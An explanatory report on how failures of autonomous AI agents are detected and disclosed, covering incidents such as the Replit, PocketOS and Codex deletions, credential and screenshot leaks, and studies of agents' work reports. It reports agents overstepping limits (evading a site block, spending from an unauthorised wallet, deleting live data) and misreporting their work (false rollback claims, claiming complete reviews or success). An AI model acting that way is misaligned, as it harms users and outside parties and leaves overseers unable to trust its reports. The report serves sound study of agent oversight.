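# When failures of autonomous AI agents become visible to users and overseers

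## What it means for an agent's failure to become visible

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a browser or an email account. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, and the developer is the company that built the model inside it. These are usually different organisations in ordinary commercial use, but a developer that tests its own agent is also its operator.

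Other definitions are similar. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products, has a stricter definition. It includes only systems that work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, handle loosely specified tasks, and change their environment as well as converse.

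That last condition matters most for how failures come to light. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only after a reader believes it or runs the code it contains, and that reader is then well placed to notice when something goes wrong. An agent can do the damage itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended system changes and left the computer unusable. That failure harmed the user, but a failure can also harm an outside party, someone who suffers the effects of an agent they do not run. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's server with requests. The server's owner sees the traffic but doesn't know whose agent sent it, while the agent's operator may have the prices they wanted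 and no reason to look further.

### Incidents and near misses

From here on, an incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or crossed a limit someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both. For example, an agent that breaks out of its test environment but touches nothing outside it has crossed a limit and could have caused harm, but did not.

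Official definitions tend to be narrower. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm (injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, damage to property) and classifies near misses as "hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions and found no agreement on whether unrealised harm counts.

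The broader definition has a practical advantage for agents because an operator with good records can often establish that an agent crossed a limit, whereas the harm may have fallen on an outside party whom nobody has asked. The drawback is that a harmless breach and a destroyed database each count as one failure, so any count needs to be reported with the severity of the failures.

### Three settings

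Agents fail in customer use, in a developer's internal use (staff using agents on the company's own code and systems), and in tests or training runs, where the developer sets tasks to measure or improve a model. Many of the best documented incidents of 2026 occurred during tests or training.

An agent's failure during a test can affect systems outside the test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in June 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models, working on a research task graded by another model, downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site had blocked the agent's first request, but the agent found a way around the block. The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also began in a test.

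In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) code how an event came to light separately from whether a real party suffered a real consequence. A controlled test on a live system can have a victim, while a famous exploit may have none on record. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues coded the event as a demonstrated capability because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

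A test incident establishes that a particular model, with particular tools, can behave in a certain way. It doesn't show how often that would happen in customer use, because testers may pick hard or tempting tasks, switch off safeguards, or work with a model that no customer has. Failures in training can affect later products more directly. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Forlini quotes on the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it still rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time. If he is right, a failure that nobody notices during training is worse than the same failure in a one-off test, because later versions of the model may inherit it.

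Customer incidents involve real permissions, real data and users who are not watching closely, which a test can only imitate. But they are poor evidence about causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that public reports generally leave out the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes as it works) and its browser history.

Internal use is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. The same company develops and operates the agent and may also be the party harmed, so an incident may stay private unless the company publishes it or someone forces it to. Staufer and colleagues set out to document agents, but even they covered only products open to the public.

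### Five dates and two lags

A failure becomes visible in stages, and it helps to keep five dates apart:

1. the agent's first harmful action;
2. the first notice by anyone that something is wrong;
3. attribution, which means establishing that a particular agent caused the event;
4. notice to the people or organisations that the event affected;
5. the first public account.

Detection lag is the time from the first harmful action until someone first notices, and disclosure lag is the time from that action until the first public account. If an agent crossed a limit without doing harm, both lags are measured from the crossing. The order of later events can vary, and some may never happen. A victim may be the first to notice, or may go public before anyone has identified an agent as the cause.

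In an OpenAI test on 26 June 2026, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September, according to Forlini, and published it in the middle of October. The disclosure lag was about 110 days. The detection lag was between 67 and 96 days, depending on the day in September, or less if the wallet's owner noticed the payment earlier.

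The case was not unusual. By then, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, which the company had found or disclosed only months later. Late detection and late disclosure are different problems. A long detection lag means the monitoring was weak, but if the company found an incident quickly and the people who knew about it delayed disclosure, better monitoring would not have made it public sooner.

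Detection lags can be measured only for failures that somebody eventually found. An average over these cases will tend to understate how long failures stay hidden, because it leaves out the ones that are still undiscovered. The average looks especially short for recent failures, since one that happened a month ago and has already surfaced cannot have a lag longer than a month.

### Who can see what

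The user, who gives the agent its task, sees whatever the product displays, which varies widely. Among the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025, ten offered detailed traces of the agent's actions with its reasoning, and six offered summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9% of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, and several interviewees asked for a record to review afterwards. Such a record is especially important for detection lag, because a user who was away from the screen has nothing else to go by.

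The operator of an agent is often its user, but sometimes a company runs the agent for its customers. That company can inspect its own servers, accounts and databases if it keeps logs of them, but it generally cannot inspect the model. The developer's view is roughly the reverse. According to Chocron and colleagues, a company that hosts a model for others sees each call to the model and the account behind it, but not what the agent then does in the world. One company can see both sides only when the developer is also the operator, as in its own tests. The OpenAI cases suggest that even such a company can miss failures if nobody reads the records.

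Outside parties see the damage and the traffic, but often neither shows that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented default for disclosing that the system is an AI. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise the agent, while six used identifiers that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser. The date of attribution should therefore be recorded separately. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately found anomalies in its own evaluation, and attribution came only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary investigation can solve single cases like this, but they worry about the volume of cases. They propose that an authorised body plant a distinctive string in material the agent will read, then ask the model's host to search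 a narrow window of its logs for that string. This would work only for agents that rely on a hosted model.

Regulators and the press mostly see what others give them. Regulators can compel disclosure, though not always with much success. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI over its tests on 16 November 2026 and alleges in the complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted correspondence. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and had notified the organisations concerned. No court has tested the allegations. Reporters work from filings like this one, victims' accounts and developers' disclosure pages.

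Since no single observer sees everything, automated monitoring by any one of them will miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services used by customers, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The incidents were not specific to agents, so the figure applies to agents only loosely. If anything, agent failures would probably be harder to report, because the person in a position to report one may not know that an agent was involved.

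### Why a public count is hard to read

Suppose the number of publicly known agent incidents doubles in a year. Have agents become more dangerous? Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count cannot answer this, because it mixes the scale of use, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and the propensity of people to observe and report what happened. Observing and reporting are worth separating, since they depend on different people. That gives four factors:

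**public incidents = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share reported**

The failure rate is the probability that a single run contains a given kind of failure. The share noticed is the fraction of those failures that anyone notices, and the share reported is the fraction of noticed failures that reach a public account. With invented numbers, start from 100,000 runs, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a share noticed of 20% and a share reported of 25%:

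| What changes | Failures | Noticed | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Runs double to 200,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Failure rate doubles to 2 in 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Share noticed doubles to 40% | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Share reported doubles to 50% | 100 | 20 | 10 |

A newspaper reader sees only the last column. In the bottom two rows, the agents behaved exactly as they did before. The count can double even while agents improve. If the number of runs quadruples and the failure rate halves, twice as many failures occur and the public total is again ten, although each run is safer.

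The share of failures that a company reports can greatly affect the public count. The California complaint alleges at least 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests, of which the company had made 27 public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI had reported at most 34% of them. Publishing the rest would have nearly tripled the public count with no change in any agent's behaviour. The 80 include only the failures that somebody noticed, so the total number remains unknown.

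Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead of absolute numbers, because a constant bias drops out of the comparison. This is sensible if the bias is constant, but OpenAI's changed in 2026 because the company set up its disclosure page only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Comparing its public incidents before and after July would largely measure the page's effect on disclosure.

The formula gives only an expected count, and the actual count can be far from it when the numbers are small. If failures are independent and the expected number is five, chance alone will produce ten or more about 3% of the time. The formula also works best for one kind of failure at a time, since people notice and report a deleted database far more readily than a misfiled email. Finally, it assumes that each failure produces one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeats of the same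 failure as an open problem. Counting them once or many times makes a large difference to the total when several hundred agents join a single attack.

### When a visible failure damages trust

Many visible failures change nobody's mind about agents. Poor visibility alone doesn't put people off either. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* could trust an agent despite gaps in what they saw of it, particularly when other safeguards gave them confidence. A combination of three things probably turns a visible failure into a loss of trust, though this is inferred from cases rather than measured.

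Failures differ in severity. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, ranks agents' actions by their stakes and by how easily someone can undo them in its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. It lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A mistake in a sandbox can, in principle, be undone.

It also has to be clear that an agent caused the failure. If a company loses a database and nobody knows why, it has had an outage, and its customers will blame the company. The loss becomes evidence about agents only once someone can show that an agent issued the command that caused it.

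Finally, someone has to believe the person who was harmed. Hugging Face had its own reconstruction of the attack, and OpenAI later confirmed the source. In another example from Chocron and colleagues, a customer-retention agent discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. The recipient has seen the whole failure first-hand, but her only evidence is a handful of emails with the company's name on them. The company never asked for harassment and may sincerely tell her that it sent nothing of the kind.

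## Deleted databases and files: failures the user sees at once

Someone whose database has just vanished rarely struggles to prove that an agent was responsible, whereas the recipient of a harassing email may struggle to prove that an agent sent it. Three deletions became widely known in 2025 and 2026, all in customer use rather than in developers' tests. The user apparently knew about the loss within a day in each case, and within minutes in two.

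### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions, a practice known as vibe coding. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

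The agent could do more than Lemkin realised. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* explains that Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, and that the agent could write to it directly. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two databases. He had also ordered a code freeze and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze, so it depended on the agent's compliance.

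On the ninth day, after some database queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin returned to the project and found the records gone. In posts from 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he dated the deletion to the previous day.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had deleted the database without permission. It also told him, falsely, that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database and that every earlier version was gone. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent gave the wrong answer because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin learned of the loss quickly, but for a while he was wrong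 about how bad it was because he had relied on the agent's answer.

He was already posting daily about his vibe coding, and the post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July that the deletion was unacceptable. He promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported.

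### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a version of the system kept for testing.

The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at Railway, its hosting company. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found an access token (a string that works like a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command. The whole process took nine seconds.

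Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he did not know it could delete anything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, while conceding that the setup steps led users towards the broadest one. They agree that a deletion sent through Railway's API, the interface that other software uses, took effect at once and could not be undone. The same deletion made by hand in Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour grace period.

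Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes, so he probably noticed the deletion sooner than that. He then asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a written confession, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation after the fact, which may not describe what led to the command. The command itself, which Railway also published, is much better evidence.

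The extent of the damage took far longer to establish. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so Crane believed they were gone too. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving at rental desks to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off-site.

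By the time Crane published his post, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data, and he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. The post therefore doesn't support the 30-hour outage reported in an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Crane's post reached 6.5 million on X, according to Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds*.

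### Matt Shumer's home directory, July 2026

On 10 July 2026, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the AI investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's documents and settings. He had given a clean-up task to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent started by the main agent got a folder's location wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the entire home directory. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

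Shumer apparently noticed the deletion while it was still running, so the detection lag was about as short as possible. He stopped the process himself, but it had already deleted a lot. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot of the agent running the command. He posted about the incident the same day, and one article collected by the AI Incident Database reported that the post had 4.5 million views. The database's summary includes neither an explanation from the agent nor the amount he recovered.

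On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated a handful of reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most often happened when users had turned on full access mode and were running Codex without automatic review of its actions and without a sandbox, which would have confined it to certain folders. The agent tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the location of the home directory, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux was describing the usual pattern rather than Shumer's case in particular, though the details fit.

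Another developer, Joey Kudish, described a similar failure to his followers. The agent finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he had not requested. It passed the wrong folder path to a sub-agent, which started deleting his home directory. He recovered his files from backups.

### Why these failures surface quickly

Lemkin, Crane and Shumer noticed the deletions quickly because the loss was abrupt and affected the person running the agent. All three needed the missing data almost immediately. If an agent had deleted an old archive instead, its owner might not have noticed for months. A leaked password can also go unnoticed for a long time, because its owner still has it.

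Attribution was quick because the agent's own log, or its conversation with the user, contained the command that did the damage. Nobody had to work out whether a hacker or a failing disk was responsible. Customers at the rental desk that Saturday morning had no such log and saw only that the firm had lost their reservations.

The short disclosure lags also depended on all three users being able to reach a large audience on X and choosing to do so. Many people can't, and a support thread from the same month suggests how much difference this makes. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API call and lost live data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether the data could be recovered. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread later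 closed automatically as "solved".

The customer describes making the call personally and mentions no agent, so this was apparently not an agent incident. But it exposed the same weakness, and Railway gave API deletions a 48-hour grace period only after Crane's post. There may be technical reasons why Railway could recover one database and not the other, but the size of the audience probably also played a part.

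Some agent failures have become public through similarly obscure channels. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) reproduces a complaint that a user in Australia posted on OpenAI's developer forum. The user reports that Codex deleted files from the desktop and several project folders on 7 March 2026, four months before Shumer's loss, and calls it "another confirmed case". Codex was running GPT-5.4 in full access mode. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* lists a Claude Code user, known only by a Reddit name, who reported losing about 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. Nobody has independently verified the report.

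Those cases became public, but others may not have. In *Poll*, written the week of the PocketOS post, the programmer Herb Sutter says he regularly hears of agents unexpectedly deleting production data across companies and industries. He names no companies, so his remark can't be used to count incidents, but it suggests that many victims tell only their colleagues. A company that restores its database from a backup in an hour has little reason to announce the loss.

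### What the first case changed

Within 72 hours Masad had announced a set of changes, and by the end of July 2025 the most important one, separate databases for development and live use, was in beta testing, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's documentation page *Development and production* now states that a published app gets its own live database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

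These measures applied to Replit alone. The table compares them with the conditions in the two later cases.

| Replit's fix | PocketOS, April 2026 | Shumer, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases, with the agent limited to the test one by default | Staging was separate, but the token reached live data | No database involved; the agent could write to the whole home directory |
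| One-click restore | Deletion through the API had no undo | `rm -rf` has no undo |
| Planning-only mode, in which the agent changes nothing | Cursor offered one, but the agent was free to make changes | The agent was in a high-autonomy mode |
| Agent must search the platform's documentation | The agent's reply said it had not read Railway's documentation | Of little use against a wrong folder path |

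The first row matters most. PocketOS already had the separation that Replit introduced, but that separation failed because the agent could read a file containing a token with access to everything. Separate environments help only if the agent's credentials are separate too.

Other agents made the same kind of mistake. Three days after Shumer's loss, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran his test suite and then a clean-up that emptied tables in his live database, because the address labelled as the test database pointed to the live one. On 28 July, a Claude Opus 5 agent that was repairing the structure of a personal project gave a tool the address of the live database instead of a disposable one, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. The AI Incident Database records both cases, and its record of the second states that the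 developer had given the agent access to live data. Railway's new grace period would not have helped Lemos even if he had been a customer, because it covers the deletion of a whole volume and his agent emptied tables inside a running database.

Agents have also deleted files in users' home directories. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac after adding `~/`, shorthand for the home directory, to the end of a deletion command meant for a few project folders. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis of the log. Seven months later, OpenAI's agent caused the same kind of loss through `$HOME`, which also refers to the home directory.

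The same cause recurred in different products, in the sense that each agent could destroy live data while doing a task that didn't require it, and no person had to approve the command. The mistakes that set off the deletions were different. A very public failure led Replit to repair its own product, but users of other products remained exposed to much the same risk. The later cases don't show that Replit's fix failed, since none of them happened on Replit. They also don't show that agents became more prone to deleting things, because the number of people running coding agents was changing at the same time.

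### Distrust in words and in use

Lemkin's posts after the deletion were a poor predictor of whether he would keep using Replit. He asked on X how anyone on earth could use it in production, and he wrote that AI agents were incredibly powerful but "cannot be trusted". California Insider reported that on 22 July, within a week of losing his database, he said he had started using Replit again. He was still using it when SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) appeared on 26 July, and he credited what he called "mega improvements".

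Experiments on older kinds of automation have found both reactions. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Robinette, Li and colleagues found the opposite in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). All 26 participants followed a robot guide in a staged fire, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

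There is less evidence on how long the effect lasts. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that trust dropped after a fault, then recovered gradually as the work went on. That recovery took place within a laboratory experiment, so it doesn't show whether a company that lost its data would still be wary a year later.

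Control also seems to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Replit's restore button and planning mode gave Lemkin more of roughly this kind of control, which may be part of why he came back.

None of these experiments tested an agent that had just destroyed the participant's own work, and participants could switch from a forecasting algorithm to an alternative while losing very little. Lemkin, by contrast, was nine days into building an app without a developer, so giving up Replit would have meant starting again elsewhere, probably with another agent.

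Users can also keep using an agent but trust it with less. SaaStr recommended vibe coding for prototypes and non-critical applications, and traditional development for anything the business depends on. Kudish said GPT-5.6 Sol needed to be "toned down". This loss of trust might barely show in the developer's usage figures, because a customer who revokes an agent's access to live data still counts as an active user.

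## Leaked credentials and false reports of success: failures that look like finished work

In November 2026 the network security company NordLayer published the case of a coding agent that had sent a file of production passwords, which protect a company's live systems, to an outside AI service. It did this in 10 sessions over three weeks while doing its task correctly. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which the agent could not find its configuration file and collected all the variables stored on the computer, including live passwords.

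The model inside a coding agent usually runs on the model developer's servers, so the agent sends whatever it reads there. It can therefore leak a password file just by opening it. This is less dangerous than a thief getting the passwords, but the owner should still replace them, and can do so only after learning of the leak.

It is unclear how long that took here. If nobody noticed until the tenth session, the detection lag was about three weeks. But Udinmwen also writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so someone may have objected earlier, and the agent may have started its next session with no record of it. The agent later admitted the leak, but as in the PocketOS case, a record of what it sent would be better evidence than its own account.

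NordLayer sells monitoring tools, so it gains when companies worry about what their agents send out, and one case from a vendor isn't enough to tell how common such leaks are. But the case illustrates why they are harder to notice than a deleted database, because the user got the right result and had lost nothing.

### Screenshots in public view

A much larger set of leaks, also from customer use, came to light in September 2026. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a site where developers store and review code.

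Developers had asked their agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked. A screenshot is the obvious proof, but GitHub accepts images for a code review only through the browser, and coding agents work from the command line. Some agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository (a project folder on GitHub) and linked to them, which let anyone who knew where to look see them, not just the reviewers.

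At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. The agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted to the employee's personal GitHub account, which the manufacturer's security team did not see. The utility company, as an outside party, had even less chance of noticing. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the manufacturer. In 93% of the cases, employees or their agents had likewise created the repositories under the employees' own usernames.

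A workaround like this can also spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing unreleased features.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour in a test, using Claude Code with Opus 5 on a copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent openly wrote that it had created a new public repository because the images had to be hosted somewhere. A developer who read its messages closely could have caught the leak straight away, but most developers probably don't read that closely when the fix works.

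### When the agent's report is the main evidence

Many developers hand an agent a task, do something else and come back to a summary. That summary is often inaccurate, and even an accurate one can leave out a leaked credential, because the agent was asked about the bug it was fixing and not about every file it opened.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined coding agents' summaries of their work in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random, obtained 435 usable work reports, and compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or that went beyond what it established, in 162 reports (37%), and more than one in 100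 of those.

Few of these claims are pure invention. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the work never reached the pull request (the proposed change the user was waiting for). Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version, which was still running.

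In both cases, a user who checked for the usual signs of competent work would have found them. The tests had passed and the service was healthy, but neither fact showed that the agent's claims were true.

Once a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took far longer, raising the mean to nearly 13 minutes, but that is still a modest amount of time. False reports probably do more harm when nobody challenges them, because later work then relies on them.

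### How often agents claim too much

Real sessions show what happens in practice, but researchers can't control the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review jobs in a test environment, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so an agent could have read them all.

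The scoring was lenient. A file counted as opened if the model had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Among those incomplete runs:

- in 52.8%, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review;
- in 27.5%, it said nothing about the gap;
- in 19.6%, it admitted the gap.

The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, through a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

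Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, at 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

In another experiment, making agents share the work with sub-agents led them to open more files. But when a review still fell short, the six models tested failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases.

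These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined them mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They warn against applying the figures to agents' work in general.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents report success on tasks they failed. On AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, the state of a database shows whether the task was done, regardless of what the agent says. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

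These results can't be meaningfully averaged because they are shares of different things. Advani's figure is a share of failed tasks, while Yang and colleagues' 37% is a share of all reports, including many on work that went well. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reviews in 55% of all their runs. False or misleading reports were common in all three studies, which cover both tests and real use.

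Researchers agree less about when to expect false reports of success. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, and that agents are more likely to claim they have finished when the real work is harder or duller, but they did not test this. Advani found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Both could be right if agents do less work whenever nobody checks, but that is a guess.

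Training against the problem has not removed it so far. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure had reduced its false claims. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The rate might have been higher without that work.

User complaints don't reveal how many false reports there are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems it found, a figure that Smyth and colleagues cite. But the study counted only problems that a developer visibly corrected, so it missed any false report that the developer believed.

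### Finding the error in a long record

If the summary is unreliable, reading the full record of the run often settles the matter, but not always. Yang and colleagues started from 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had conceded, so they knew where to look. They still could not classify 56 of the claims, because the record did not show the state of the work at the relevant moment. A reviewer who starts without a complaint also has to find the suspect claim.

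Models can do some of the work of checking reports against records. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. Their own detector, which used what they had learned about common kinds of error, caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. They scored both against their own annotations, so the detector may have scored higher partly because it was built on the same idea of what counts as an error.

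Advani's results are less encouraging about models used as judges. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete, and on AppWorld they also treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. Simple statistical classifiers reliably detected false success within each benchmark, but that doesn't show they would work on a new one.

All of these checks compare what an agent claimed with what it did, so they would catch an agent that reports unfinished work as done. They might miss the agent in NordLayer's case, because an accurate report on a correct code review contains no false claim. To catch that failure, someone has to ask whether the agent should have opened the password file at all.

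### How closely users watch

A user who is watching the agent work can ask that question at the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

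Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, which is still a form of oversight.

That seems right for failures the user can see. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that is fixing the right bug at a reasonable speed gives the user neither reason to step in, even if it has just read a file of passwords. So a higher rate of interruptions is little evidence that experienced users would catch a leak.

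Agents are harder to supervise when they run for a long time. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Complex tasks produce the longest records and also get less supervision. Among outside customers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

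Anthropic could study only its own models and could not see checks that customers made elsewhere. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from dissatisfied users leaving, since people who reach 750 sessions were presumably happy with the agent.

The default has also changed since the study, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run in a mode that uses an automatic classifier on the agent's tool calls. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. The February figures reflect users' choices when approval was the default, and supervision is probably lighter now.

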